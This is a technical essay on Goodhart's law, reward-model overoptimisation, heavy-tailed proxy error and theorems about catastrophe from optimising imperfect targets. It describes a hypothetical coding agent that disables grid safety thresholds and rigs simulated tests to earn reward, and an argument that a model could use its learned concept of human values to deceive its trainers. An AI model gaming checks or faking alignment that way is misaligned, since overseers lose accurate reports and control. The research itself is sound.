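Most of these comparisons are between one network and another, and they use pictures, captions and videos rather than judgements of value. The reward model in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* offers a more direct comparison for value, and it was weak on summaries that people had improved by shortening them. That model dates from 2020 and today's are far more capable, so the gap may well be smaller now. Average scores can still mislead, because a model can match people almost perfectly on ordinary cases and be noticeably worse on a particular kind of unusual one.

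### What search does to an accurate concept

Image classifiers provide a clearer example of a concept that is accurate on ordinary inputs and fails under search. To make what researchers call an adversarial example, someone takes a photograph of an apple, works out which small change to each pixel would raise the network's score for "toaster", and makes all the changes at once. People still see an apple with barely perceptible noise, but the network classifies it as a toaster with high confidence. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* points out that concepts can fail this way even when nobody wants a mistake. An image optimised for the highest possible "apple" score also drifts away from what people would call an apple.

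The essay describes the optimisation pressure needed to produce adversarial examples as very small. The change in the pixels is very small, but the pressure measured in nats probably is not. The noise has to follow a precise pattern across thousands of pixels, so a system that sampled ordinary photographs and kept the highest-scoring one would be very unlikely to come across it. Adversarial examples therefore show that accuracy on ordinary photographs is weak evidence about what a directed search will find, but they do not show that mild selection fails.

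Ordinary testing is weak evidence even for undirected search. Suppose a developer checks a concept on 1,000 random cases and finds no serious mistakes. The true rate of serious mistakes could still be 0.3%, since at that rate 1,000 checks would all come back clean one time in twenty. If the mistaken cases also get the highest scores, as a crash did at the railway junction, best-of-1,000 would select a mistake 95% of the time. Keeping that chance below 1% would require an error rate of about one in 100,000, and confirming that rate with the same confidence would take about 300,000 clean checks. The developer has to test far more cases than the system will search, and draw them from the same distribution the system searches.

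Changes to training may bring a network's concepts closer to human ones. The same essay describes an experiment in which Fort and colleagues trained classifiers on several resolutions of each image at once and required the classification to stay the same across them. According to the essay, the classifiers became much harder to fool, and the attacks that still worked changed the images in ways that people could recognise. One attack turned a cloud into a mountain by adding a dark outline and reusing the white pixels as snow. Another turned an elephant into a dinosaur by colouring it green and giving it spikes.

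If that account is right, it partly supports both sides. A network can learn a concept whose errors are closer to human errors, and that should raise the turning point. But the ordinary classifiers had also learned from photographs, and their agreement with people on normal images did not reveal what was missing. The human-like concept depended on a feature of the design, as the convergent abstraction hypothesis predicts. It is much harder to test whether concepts such as honesty or harm depend on similar features, because nobody can settle a disputed case by looking at an image.

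### Having a concept and acting on it

Even if a system learns a very accurate concept, this does not show that the concept guides what the system does. In Wentworth's view, pointing a system at human values is much harder than getting it to learn them. The failure he most expected was a system optimised to look as if it worked as people wanted, which does not require any intention to deceive.

One critic went further and argued that natural abstractions might make deliberate deception more likely. If a network first learns human values as part of its model of the world, that knowledge need not determine its goals. A system with other goals could use its concept of human values to work out which answers its trainers will reward, and a more accurate concept would make its imitation more convincing. Wentworth mostly agreed that his argument does not rule this out.

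*Convergence Without Understanding* gives some reason to take the distinction seriously in current networks. The models agreed mostly in the layers that process the input, before they reach a decision, and agreed most on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. They represented the question similarly but used that representation differently. The experiment tested reasoning, not values, but it suggests that evidence for the fidelity claim may not support the use claim.

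A questionnaire mostly tests whether a language model can predict what people say about a case, such as whether it would be wrong to hide a mistake from a customer. To find out whether the concept guides the model's behaviour, researchers have to give it a task in which hiding the mistake earns a higher score and see what it does.

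## When does the error in a target outweigh what it gets right?

If a model can score higher by hiding a mistake, the proxy contains an error, because it overrates that answer. Whether such errors matter depends on how many of the highest-scoring options rank that high because the proxy overrates them.

The usual model writes the score of each option as

S = V + E,

where V is its true value and E is the proxy's error. An option can be an answer, a plan or a whole trained model. Optimisation means keeping only the options with the highest scores, and a smaller share kept means more pressure. The turning point is the share below which the average V of the remaining options begins to fall.

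### Normally distributed error

Suppose true value V and error E are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and equal variances. They are then interchangeable in the sum, so each accounts for half the score on average, whatever the score. An option that scores 6 has an expected true value of 3. In general, the expected share due to true value is Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(E)), so if the error has a third of the variance of true value, three quarters of a high score comes from true value on average.

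If V has a standard deviation of 1, the top 1% of options by score have an average score of 3.77 and an average true value of 1.88. For the top 0.1%, the averages are 4.76 and 2.38. The average score is always twice the average true value, but the true value keeps rising however strict the selection.

Decision theorists call this kind of overestimate the optimiser's curse. Even if each estimate is unbiased, the option ranked first has probably been overestimated. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) combines the curse with Goodhart's law and concludes that optimising a measure "however weakly" makes the system more likely to miss its target. This is a poor objection to weak optimisation because, in the normal case, the chosen options fall short of their scores but are still better than options chosen at random.

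### A rare, large error

Suppose that V is again standard normal, but the proxy scores 999 options in 1,000 exactly right and the remaining one 10 too high, whatever its true value. The correlation between score and true value is 0.95, compared with 0.71 in the previous example, so this proxy is much better by the usual test. The last column of the table gives the results with normal error for comparison.

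| Options kept | Average score | Share with the +10 error | Average true value | Average true value with normal error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 0.01 | 0.1% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Top 10% | 1.84 | 1% | 1.74 | 1.24 |
| Top 1% | 3.43 | 10% | 2.43 | 1.88 |
| Top 0.1% | 10.0 | 100% | 0.00 | 2.38 |
| Top 0.01% | 11.8 | 100% | 1.75 | 2.80 |

Correct scores almost never exceed 4, and overrated options almost never score below 6. The overrated options therefore stay in the selection as it narrows, until they are all that is left at the top 0.1%. Their average true value is zero because the error was assigned at random. The average true value of the selection peaks at 2.44, at about the top 0.85%. Up to that point, this proxy outperforms the one with normal error.

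True value recovers in the last row because all the errors are the same size. Once only overrated options remain, the differences between their scores reflect true value again. This would not happen if the errors had no upper limit. Suppose a tenth of the overrated options had an error of +30 instead, a tenth of those +90, and so on. Average true value would then be about zero at the top 0.1%, the top 0.01% and every further tenfold cut, and would not exceed about 0.9 in between.

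### Light and heavy tails

An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds x falls more slowly than any exponential function as x grows. Suppose one option has a true value of 1 and another has a true value of 0. The first scores above s only if its error exceeds s − 1, and the second only if its error exceeds s.

With standard normal error, the better option is 17 times as likely to score above 3 and about 15,000 times as likely to score above 10, so a higher score is always stronger evidence of value. With exponential error averaging 1, the better option is 2.7 times as likely to pass any high threshold, so beyond some point a higher score provides no further evidence. With a power law in which the probability of an error above x is 1/x³, the better option is 3.4 times as likely to score above 3, but only 1.4 times as likely to score above 10 and 1.03 times as likely to score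 above 100. An extreme score is therefore almost no evidence of value, and selecting for it is little better than choosing at random.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for best-of-N, assuming that true value has an upper limit and that the error is independent of it. As N grows, true value approaches its maximum with normal error, levels off with Laplace error (a two-sided exponential), and returns to the average of the base distribution with heavy-tailed error. In the paper's simulations, a closer correlation between score and true value delayed and reduced the decline but did not prevent it. One slightly heavy-tailed error distribution produced no decline up to N = 512, although the theorem implies a decline at some larger N.

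El-Mhamdi and Hoang had earlier named some of these outcomes in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. Further optimisation is useless under a weak Goodhart's law and harmful under a strong one. In their example of the weak form, true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the error is exponential. If the error averages 0.1, true value levels off at 0.90. If it averages 1, true value levels off at 0.58, barely above the 0.5 that random choice would give. With power-law error instead, true value rose and then fell back to 0.5, which is the strong form.

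*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) added the benign form, in which the correlation between score and true value among the top options fades to zero while true value keeps rising. Normally distributed error has this effect, so a vanishing correlation among the best candidates does not mean that selection has begun to do harm. The paper also limits "strong" to cases where true value falls to its minimum, so it classes a return to the average as weak, whereas the earlier scheme classed it as strong.

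When the error follows a power law, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest keeping at least a share √(1/ρ² − 1) of the options, where ρ is the correlation between score and true value. With a correlation of 0.9 this is about half, and keeping only the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is a warning about one family of errors, not a general formula for the turning point. In the worked example, it would rule out keeping less than the top 32%, although the true turning point is at 0.85%. In another of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, where true value also followed a power law, the harm did not appear until about the top one in four million.

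### Catastrophic Goodhart

Kwa and colleagues showed that a penalty on KL divergence can fail completely as a safeguard if the proxy's error is heavy-tailed. In their proof, they make scores above a very high threshold t slightly more common and leave everything else in its old proportions.

Suppose the probability of a score above t is 1/t³. A model that produces scores above 1,000 one time in a hundred raises its average score by about 15 and adds about 0.15 nats of KL divergence. Producing scores above one million one time in 100,000 gives the same increase but adds only 0.0003 nats. Even rarer and higher scores can bring the divergence arbitrarily close to zero for the same increase. With an exponential tail, where the probability of a score above t is e^(−t), the same two changes each raise the average score by about 10 and add about 10 nats. Rarer and higher scores no longer reduce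 the divergence, so a limit on KL divergence does limit the average score.

The failure therefore requires true value to be light-tailed, the proxy's errors to make the score heavy-tailed, and a penalty severe enough to hold the divergence near zero. The average score can then grow without limit while average true value is no better than the base model's. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart". The name is a little misleading, since the optimisation only fails to improve true value, and a small divergence also prevents the average of a light-tailed true value from falling far. The theorem shows only that such models exist. Whether training would find one depends on the training process, and the researchers describe these models as one family among many that score well.

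Even so, the result is a problem for the restraint claim. If errors are heavy-tailed, no KL limit above zero guarantees that a higher score reflects any real improvement. A bounded score would avoid this problem, but it can introduce other errors. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose profits really are heavy-tailed. If its reward is capped in both directions, the agent has no incentive to keep a loss from growing once it passes the cap.

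Best-of-N is less exposed because it can multiply an output's probability by at most N, so it can't jump straight to the most extreme scores. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that the score best-of-N reaches grows only as a power of log N for a class of distributions that includes many heavy tails, though not power laws. But the bound limits only the score, and true value can still fall back to the average.

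Kwa and colleagues then examined the tails of the scores from two open reward models, one small and one medium-sized. They scored 30,000 random strings of tokens with each model, and 16,000 texts written by an ordinary chat model with the larger one. The scores of the written texts were roughly normally distributed. The tail of the larger model's scores on random strings was ambiguous, but random strings are a much less realistic base distribution. They concluded that the scores are probably light-tailed, which suggests, but does not prove, that the errors are light-tailed too.

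### When error depends on true value

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found a turning point, but there should be none if the errors are roughly normal, as the scores are, and independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent of true value. They also think it possible that a better search might find heavy tails in the open reward models, or that the reward models in the earlier experiments had them.

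Dependence alone is not enough to produce a turning point. If value and error are jointly normal, Majka and El-Mhamdi find that the share of a high score due to true value is

(Var(V) + Cov(V, E)) / Var(S).

This share is the same at every score, so optimisation either always helps or, if large errors correlate strongly enough with low values, does harm from the start.

A turning point can appear when the spread of the error differs between good and bad options. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-N as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring incorrect one. Suppose both kinds of answer have normally distributed scores, with means μc and μw and standard deviations σc and σw. If correct answers score higher on average but incorrect ones vary more, accuracy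 first rises with N and then falls towards zero. The incorrect answers catch up at roughly

N = exp((μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²)).

When correct answers score 1 higher on average, with a standard deviation of 1, incorrect answers with a standard deviation of 1.5 catch up at an N of about 7. With a standard deviation of 1.25 they need about 3,000 draws, and with 1.1 about 5 × 10²¹, more than anyone will ever sample. The formula is a rough approximation, especially for small N, but it illustrates how a modest difference in spread can decide whether weak optimisation is weak enough. Such a difference is plausible, since there are usually more ways to be wrong than right and some of them are persuasive.

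Gui and colleagues show that if a proxy's error is normally distributed but has a different spread at each level of true value, selecting hard enough on the proxy picks options from the level where the spread is widest. If the proxy is least reliable about bad options, best-of-N does worse than random choice once N is large enough. In one simulation where accuracy fell like this, the proxy still ranked pairs of options correctly up to 83% of the time.

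Hard selection on a proxy can fail even when the proxy is right on average at every level of true value. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true value V is standard normal and the proxy is exact except where V is between −1 and 1, where it adds normal error with mean zero and variance 4. The highest scores come almost entirely from these middling options, because the error produces very high scores far more often than true value does. Kwa and colleagues say that average true value approaches 0 as selection gets harder, but the limit should be 1, the top of the noisy range, because normal error still favours the better options within that range. Their point still holds, because average true value would grow without limit if the error were independent of true value.

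When the error depends on true value, a heavy-tailed error can push true value far below average, rather than just returning it to average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case where the error has the same mean and variance at every level of true value, but a thicker tail at worse levels, and true value falls without limit. A heavier tail is not always worse. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example of dependent error, where small true values go with large errors, true value falls towards its minimum faster when the error has a lighter tail.

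Real errors often have a structure that no noise term describes well. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommendation system whose designers get only one parameter wrong, underestimating how much its suggestions change users' tastes. Across 100,000 settings of the system, the designers' measure of user satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8 with actual satisfaction. The setting that scored highest on the measure produced an actual satisfaction of 986, while the best available was 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not consider such a simple model strong evidence about real systems, but it shows that a measure can have a large systematic error and still correlate strongly with what it is meant to measure.

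### Approximation or generalisation?

In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a dialogue with Eli Tyre, John Wentworth rejects the view taken so far that Goodhart's law is a problem of approximation. He thinks it is about generalisation, meaning how a proxy behaves beyond the cases that shaped it. In his view, an approximation causes no trouble if it is approximately right everywhere, but human ratings are far from what people want in many situations.

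Tyre objected with an example from his own life. At 20 he decided to maximise the number of pages he read each day, and he drifted towards lighter books because they were quicker to read. He got little of what he cared about because page count was an imperfect measure of it. Light books are not an exotic case to which the measure failed to generalise.

A short calculation supports much of Wentworth's position. Suppose the proxy's error is never larger than C in either direction. The true value of the highest-scoring option is then at most 2C below that of the best option, because the proxy can overrate the first by at most C and underrate the second by at most C. This holds however hard the system searches. But the guarantee is only useful if C is small compared with the differences between the options' true values. In the worked example, C is 10 and nearly all true values lie between −4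 and 4, so guaranteeing a result within 20 of the best rules out almost nothing.

Tyre's page count fails the same test. It was never "approximately right everywhere", because it is badly wrong about light books, which are familiar. Both men accept that small errors are tolerable and large ones in some region are dangerous, and the model S = V + E applies whether or not that region is familiar. The difference between them matters more for testing, because ordinary trials will reveal a large error on familiar options, as Tyre's reading habits did, but not on options that nobody has yet thought of.

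Wentworth also mentions a loophole that helps the weak-optimisation assumption. A proxy can safely be very wrong about options that both it and people rate very low, because the system will not choose them. But he expects serious problems from optimising human ratings even "a little bit", and suggests that the modern economy already does this, leaving people visibly well off but often not very happy. That example is hard to assess without comparing it to an economy that didn't respond to people's ratings at all.

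### Measuring the errors of a real proxy

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that developers cannot know in advance which outcome to expect. Nobody can write down the true goal, so nobody can calculate the tail of the error or locate the turning point beforehand. They consider the strong form of Goodhart's law a plausible default for general-purpose AI because, in their view, avoiding it requires the error to have a thinner tail than true value. That condition is too strict. If true value is bounded and the error is normal and independent, true value still rises to its maximum even though the error has the thicker tail.

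People can measure a target's errors without writing the goal down, because they can judge individual outputs themselves or, for mathematics problems, have programs check the answers. They need to check the outputs that the system is likely to select. The highest-scoring of 64 outputs comes from the top 1% of the base distribution almost half the time, so a test of average accuracy mostly examines outputs that the system would never select. Gui and colleagues instead rank the answers to each question by score and compare how often the top answers are correct with the average for all answers. If the top answers are correct less often than average, choosing from them is worse than choosing at random.

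They applied this to public data with 32 answers per question, across several kinds of task and many reward models. Failures at the top were rare, and all were in code generation. In a separate test with 256 answers to each mathematics problem, none of four reward models showed a clear decline when given both question and answer. One did when given only the answer, with accuracy peaking at N = 4 and falling 6 percentage points by N = 256. The decline was no longer clear when a placeholder replaced the question, so the missing information was apparently not the whole cause. These results count against the strong form as a default at this level of pressure, at least for tasks with checkable answers. But the new measure predicted where a cap on N would help only about as well as ordinary ranking accuracy did.

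Measurements without such checks are easier to make but harder to interpret, because the distribution of scores alone can't show whether an extreme score comes from merit or error. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) estimates how heavy the tail of the scores is for each prompt, using the Hill estimator, a standard method that uses only the most extreme values in a sample. Using fewer values keeps the estimate focused on the tail but makes it noisier. Yano and colleagues fit two normal distributions to the scores and assume that the one with the higher mean represents the correct answers. In the worked example, their method would probably find one group centred on 0 and another on 10, and treat the overrated options as correct.

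To predict which outcome a proxy will produce, a developer would need to know how the probability of an error falls as its size grows, and whether that differs between good and bad outputs. For best-of-N, Gui and colleagues suggest plotting how quickly high scores become rarer among outputs known to be bad. The sample must also contain outputs as rare as those the system will reach. Gui and colleagues prove that no finite set of answers can rule out a decline at values of N larger than the number of answers in the set. A developer who runs best-of-100 can feasibly check that many. But a model trained to a divergence of 20 nats may always produce outputs that the base model would produce once in 485 million attempts, and a random sample small enough for people to check would be unlikely to include one.

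## Does strong optimisation of an imperfect target have to end in catastrophe?

Tests cannot show what a much harder search would find, so several researchers have tried to prove what happens in the limit of very strong optimisation. Their theorems show that an imperfect target can lead to catastrophe under fairly mild conditions, and must do so under stronger ones. But it is doubtful that the stronger conditions hold for a system that has learned human concepts from data.

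### When the proxy leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe the world by a list of attributes that people value. More of any attribute is better but uses more of a limited budget, and each attribute has a lower bound. The proxy covers only some of the attributes. The system changes the world step by step until the proxy score is as high as the budget allows.

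In their example, the designers of a recommendation system care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. True value is the sum of the four, and the budget limits the sum of their squares to 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. To add illustrative numbers, suppose these two start at 3 each, the other two start at 6 each, and nothing can fall below zero. True value starts at 18. If the system raises the proxy while keeping the two attributes in each pair equal, true value rises to 20, when all four are at 5, and then falls to 14.1 as diversity and well-being drop to zero.

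Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimisation process settles, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lower bound. If one were still above its bound, the system could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy, and score higher.

Their main theorem is that optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes true value below any chosen level, as long as a missing attribute can fall far enough. The theorem requires that, for any level of true value, the states that the available resources allow at or above that level form a closed and bounded set, even ignoring the lower bounds. Roughly, this means nobody can keep cutting one attribute for ever and make up for it with another. The proof takes the state with the highest proxy score among all those at or above the chosen level. The system can beat that score by cutting a missing attribute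 further, and any state that beats it must lie below the chosen level.

How much harm this does depends on how far the missing attribute can fall. *Against Proxy Optimization*, by the philosopher Neth, gives an example with two attributes, happiness x and beauty y. True value is x + y, and a state is feasible if 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. A system that maximises happiness alone drives beauty to its lower bound. True value ends at 4.25 if that bound is 0, at −5.7 if it is −10, and at −95.7 if it is −100. With a bound of 0, the true value of a world that starts with 3 of each attribute falls from 6 to 4.25, while that of a world that starts with 2 of each rises slightly, from 4 to 4.25.

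Neth therefore considers the theorem's condition too weak to explain why optimising a proxy does harm, since it can hold when the optimisation leaves people better off. He also considers it too strong, because it excludes any true value with a floor, meaning a limit on how bad things can get. The condition fails in such cases because every feasible state is at or above the floor, and the feasible states extend downwards without end once the lower bounds are ignored.

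His replacement, which he calls Actual Balance, compares the outcome with the present. It holds if some attribute missing from the proxy is above its minimum now, and every feasible state in which that attribute is at its minimum is worse than the present state. Optimising the proxy then ends in a worse state than doing nothing. The recommendation system meets this condition because its starting value is 18, and the best feasible state with no community well-being is worth only 17.3. It would not meet the condition if the attributes had started at 2, 2, 4 and 4. Unlimited optimisation of the incomplete proxy would then have raised true value from 12 to 14.1.

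A referee for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), made a similar complaint. The referee thought the paper's results depended heavily on the assumptions that value and cost strictly increase with every attribute, and paraphrased the main theorem as saying that going arbitrarily far does arbitrary harm unless one can go arbitrarily far without doing such harm. That is a little harsh, but it is a fair warning against reading the theorem as a discovery about AI systems.

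The theorem also assumes that the proxy stays fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can reach the best feasible state if the system holds every attribute outside the proxy constant and they keep replacing the proxy so that it always covers the attributes to which true value is most and least sensitive. But people would have to know those sensitivities, and Neth objects that anyone who could measure them would hardly need a proxy. Holding the other attributes constant may also be undesirable. Another referee pointed out that if the height of a growing tree is not in the proxy, the system has to keep cutting the tree to hold its height constant.

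The most important limitation for the weak-optimisation assumption is that the model leaves out one kind of error. Neth notes that a proxy can include everything people value and still combine it wrongly, for example by giving two attributes equal weight when one matters more. A vast amount of human writing probably covers most of the things people care about, so the errors of a network trained on it may well be of this kind. Neth also stresses that the results concern only the long run. Predicting when the harm begins would require further assumptions about the path of optimisation.

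### One wrong state can be enough

Cross and colleagues ask whether testing a system's values before deployment can rule out a catastrophic result. In their model, researchers compare the system's value function with the human one and deploy the system if the two agree closely enough. "Catastrophic" again means that unlimited optimisation drives human value to its minimum.

In a world with finitely many states, values run from 0 for the worst imaginable outcome to 1 for the best. The test limits the share of states on which the two functions may disagree. If people rate no state as perfect, a catastrophic function can pass as soon as the test allows a single disagreement. The proof constructs such a function by copying the human one and changing only the worst state's value to 1, as in the example of the junction with four states. A junction with 20 switches would have just over a million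 states, so even a test that allowed one disagreement in a million would not be strict enough.

The test is more useful when some states are perfect, because a mistaken score cannot be higher than a perfect one. A catastrophic function must then give the wrong score to every perfect state as well as to the worst state. If people regard 10% of states as perfect, a test that allows disagreement on 5% of states rules out catastrophe in this sense, provided the human function takes at least three different values.

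But the worst state can still tie for the highest value. Suppose people and the agent both valued the straight run at the junction at 1, and the agent also valued the crash at 1. A Boltzmann optimiser never changes the ratio between the probabilities of tied states. It would end with a 3% chance of a crash if it started from the distribution that gave a crash a 1% probability, and a 50% chance if it started from the uniform one. Cross and colleagues do not call this function catastrophic, because their definition requires every method of optimisation to fail.

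In a continuous world, perfect states offer no such protection. The test now allows differences up to some tolerance and requires larger differences to be rare among the states the researchers sample. However small the tolerance and the permitted rate, a catastrophic function can pass. One such function matches the human function except in two places. Its highest values are lower by less than the tolerance, so that no good state scores 1, and it has a thin spike at the worst state that rises to exactly 1. If the spike is thin enough, the researchers will almost never sample it. Testing the worst state would help, but the researchers would need to know where it was, and functions that peak arbitrarily close to it could still pass.

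The thinness of the spike supports the case for weak optimisation. If the spike takes up a billionth of the base distribution, best-of-1,000 has about a one-in-a-million chance of hitting it. Best-of-N would need about 700 million draws for a 50% chance. A stricter test makes the spike thinner, so the system has to search harder to find it. Cross and colleagues take their results as a reason to develop designs that limit optimisation, such as quantilizers. But this reasoning fails if the deployed system searches a different distribution from the one the researchers sampled.

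Cross and colleagues also consider a kind of proxy that Neth thought the earlier model neglected, which includes all the attributes people value but trades them off differently. They prove that strongly optimising such a proxy leads to the frontier, where one attribute can't be improved without reducing another. It can lead to any point on the frontier, including the one people like least. In their example, the proxy for a restaurant's AI agent includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, which the owners also value. The agent may still end up serving as many meals as possible with no regard for satisfaction.

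The loss from strongly optimising an imperfect target depends on the shape of the frontier and the size of the error in the weights. Suppose people value 2a + b, where a and b are two attributes that cannot be negative, and a system optimises a proxy without limit. If the budget requires a² + b² ≤ 1, a proxy that weights the attributes equally reaches 95% of the maximum human value, and one that reverses the weights reaches 80%. If the budget requires a + b ≤ 1, the reversed weights reach only 50%. Under the first budget, a proxy has to underweight a much more severely to fall below 80%, and the worst point on the frontier is worth 45% of the maximum. Optimisation can lead to an outcome that people rate as low as any feasible state only if the frontier contains a state for which no other feasible state is worse on every attribute. Cross and colleagues regard such frontiers as unnatural.

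### Existence and likelihood

Cross and colleagues note that they prove only that catastrophic proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce one. They do not think their spike is a natural function to learn, and they expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. Estimating the probability of catastrophe would require a prior over value functions, which assigns a probability to each function that training might produce.

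A toy example shows how much depends on that prior. Suppose the human values of 1,000 states are spread evenly between 0 and 0.9. A learned function copies these values except on 50 states chosen at random, which it gives random scores between 0 and 1. There is a 99.5% chance that at least one of these scores exceeds 0.9, in which case unlimited optimisation picks a misjudged state. But that state is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, so its average value is about 0.45, and the chance that it is the worst state is only about one in a thousand. Now suppose the function misjudges only the ten worst states, again giving them random scores between 0 and 1. It makes fewer errors and so passes a stricter accuracy test, yet there is a 65% chance that unlimited optimisation picks one of those ten.

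Cross and colleagues suggest a prior that favours simple functions, because there is evidence that machine learning also favours them. A human-like function with an added spike would presumably be more complex than one without it. But simplicity depends on the language used to describe the function. Theorists measure it by the length of the shortest program that computes the function on a universal Turing machine, an idealised general-purpose computer, and the choice of machine can make a given function's probability as high or as low as one likes. A useful prior would have to reflect what is simple for a particular kind of network trained in a particular way.

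If human values are a natural abstraction, the prior would favour them over functions with arbitrary spikes, but it might also favour a simple flawed target such as "whatever the raters approve of". Existence theorems cannot show which kind of function training will favour, so they show that safety isn't guaranteed, but not that disaster is likely.

The toy example also assumes that an average state is tolerable. That may be true of an average summary or answer, since the base distribution consists of fairly sensible text, but it is much less plausible for an average arrangement of the world.

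### How much information must a safe target contain?

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) starts from that difference. An untrained robot that moves its joints at random will probably fall over and do no harm. A superintelligent robot that pursues a random goal will rearrange the world to achieve it, and hardly any such arrangement will suit people. In the paper's model, a wrong goal is dangerous only when the agent pursues it competently, so an ignorant agent is safe.

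Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two benchmarks. The first is the best expected result of a policy chosen without any information about the environment or about what people want. The second is the best expected result of expertly optimising an objective that contains no such information. A result is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between the two. The theorem applies to objectives that depend only on outcomes, which they call consequentialist. It does not cover training a system to imitate human actions, because that objective depends on the actions themselves.

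Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Since most outages are protective shutdowns, the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The designers could forbid both tricks once they knew about them, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible tricks to forbid them all in advance.

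The theorem gives a minimum for the information that a proxy must contain about the true objective if its optimisation is to avoid catastrophe:

information in bits ≥ (1/p) · KL(c‖b).

Here c is the catastrophe threshold. The benchmark b is the average true reward from optimising an uninformed objective, plus half its standard deviation. KL(c‖b) is the divergence, in bits, between a coin that lands heads with probability c and one that lands heads with probability b. It is large when good outcomes are rare and roughly proportional to the number of bits needed to identify one safe outcome.

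The number p measures attainability. In each possible environment, a fully informed agent could bring about a given outcome with some maximum probability. Averaging this probability over the environments gives a value for each outcome, and p is the largest of these values. If a single safe outcome will probably turn out to be impossible, the proxy needs a list of alternatives, and on average the agent has to go through about 1/p of them before it reaches one it can attain.

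The idea of the proof is clearest when every outcome is either safe or unsafe. If the outcomes are divided at random into 1/p groups and only one group is attainable, the agent will choose the outcome that the proxy ranks highest in that group. The designer doesn't know which group will be attainable, so the top-ranked outcome has to be safe in most of the groups. Ensuring this for one group takes a certain amount of information, and nothing learned about one group helps with another, so the information needed adds up across the groups.

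The table applies the formula to this simple case, where b is the share of outcomes that are safe. It assumes the designer wants a safe outcome at least half the time. The inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

| Share of outcomes that are safe | Chance that an outcome is attainable | Minimum information in the proxy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | 1.1 kilobytes |
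| 1 in a million | 1 in a billion | 1.1 gigabytes |
| 1 in 10^100 | 1 in a billion | 21 gigabytes |
| 1 in 2^(8 trillion) | 1 in a billion | 500 million terabytes |

The first three amounts are small enough to supply in practice. A language model's training text is much larger, although only the part that carries information about human preferences counts. The last row is closer to what Marklund and colleagues have in mind for the coding agent. They suggest that one outcome, the whole future record of prompts, data and logs, might take terabytes to specify, and that a sufficient list might contain millions or billions of outcomes.

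But the theorem concerns only the information needed to pick out some safe outcome, not the length of a complete description. If safety depends on a small part of the record, such as whether the power stayed on and the thresholds stayed in place, far fewer bits might be enough. The bound is also only a minimum, and a proxy that meets it can still be catastrophic.

### What happens if similar outcomes have similar value?

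The theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so if a designer explains that one future with a blackout is bad, the agent learns nothing about another future that differs by a single line in a log. This assumption rules out the generalisation that a learned concept should provide. A system with the concept "blackout" can apply it to futures that no designer has described, and the fidelity claim is about how well it does this.

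Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and partly address it. They divide the outcomes into known groups, give every outcome in a group the same reward, and keep the rewards of different groups independent. The agent can then generalise perfectly within a group but not at all between groups. The same bound holds, except that p is now the chance of attaining some outcome in a group rather than one particular outcome.

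They argue that this changes little, because if similar outcomes are possible or impossible together, a group is no easier to attain than any of its members, and p stays the same. That assumption is plausible for narrow groups. If a storm rules out one future in which the grid runs without interruption all week, it also rules out another that differs only in the wording of an error message.

It is much less plausible for groups as broad as most human concepts. Suppose each outcome independently has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, and a group contains ten million outcomes. The chance that at least one is attainable is then 99.995%. If one group in a million is safe, the minimum information falls from about nine million bits to about nine bits.

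The members of a broad group are unlikely to be equally valuable. For example, "the power stays on" includes futures in which the agent kept it on by disabling the safety thresholds. A designer could split such groups until the value within each is nearly constant, but the resulting groups may be so narrow that each is hard to attain. How much information a safe objective needs therefore depends on whether any groups are both broad enough to attain and uniform enough in value. An accurate concept of a safe grid would pick out such a group, while a slightly inaccurate one might include the futures with disabled thresholds. The theorem does not determine which of these concepts a network learns.

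It also assumes that the agent knows the environment fully and maximises the proxy exactly, and that what the agent can attain carries no information about what people value. Marklund and colleagues note that developers often train a system for a limited time and then deploy it with fixed parameters. Such a system does not explicitly maximise anything once deployed, and they leave open when it would be safe.

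### The Goldilocks theorem

Marklund and colleagues also prove a result they call Goldilocks' law, which favours weaker optimisation. For any information budget above zero, there is a proxy within that budget and a level of optimisation pressure that together do better on average than the best uninformed policy.

The system in this theorem is a Boltzmann optimiser with optimising power k that starts from an even mixture of the best uninformed policies. The theorem also requires that some of these policies sometimes turn out better than others, since otherwise choosing among them would gain nothing.

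To prove it, Marklund and colleagues construct a proxy by multiplying the true reward by a small number η and adding independent random noise. Making η smaller reduces the information in the proxy as far as one likes. At zero pressure, true value rises with k at a rate equal to η times the average variance in true value among the starting policies. The noise drops out because it is as likely to favour a bad policy as a good one. Since the rate is positive, a small enough amount of pressure must help.

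This result and the information bound together imply a turning point. A proxy that contains too little information to be safe under full optimisation may still be useful under light optimisation, if the conditions of both theorems hold. Light optimisation works here because the starting mixture is already safe, so the proxy only has to improve on it a little.

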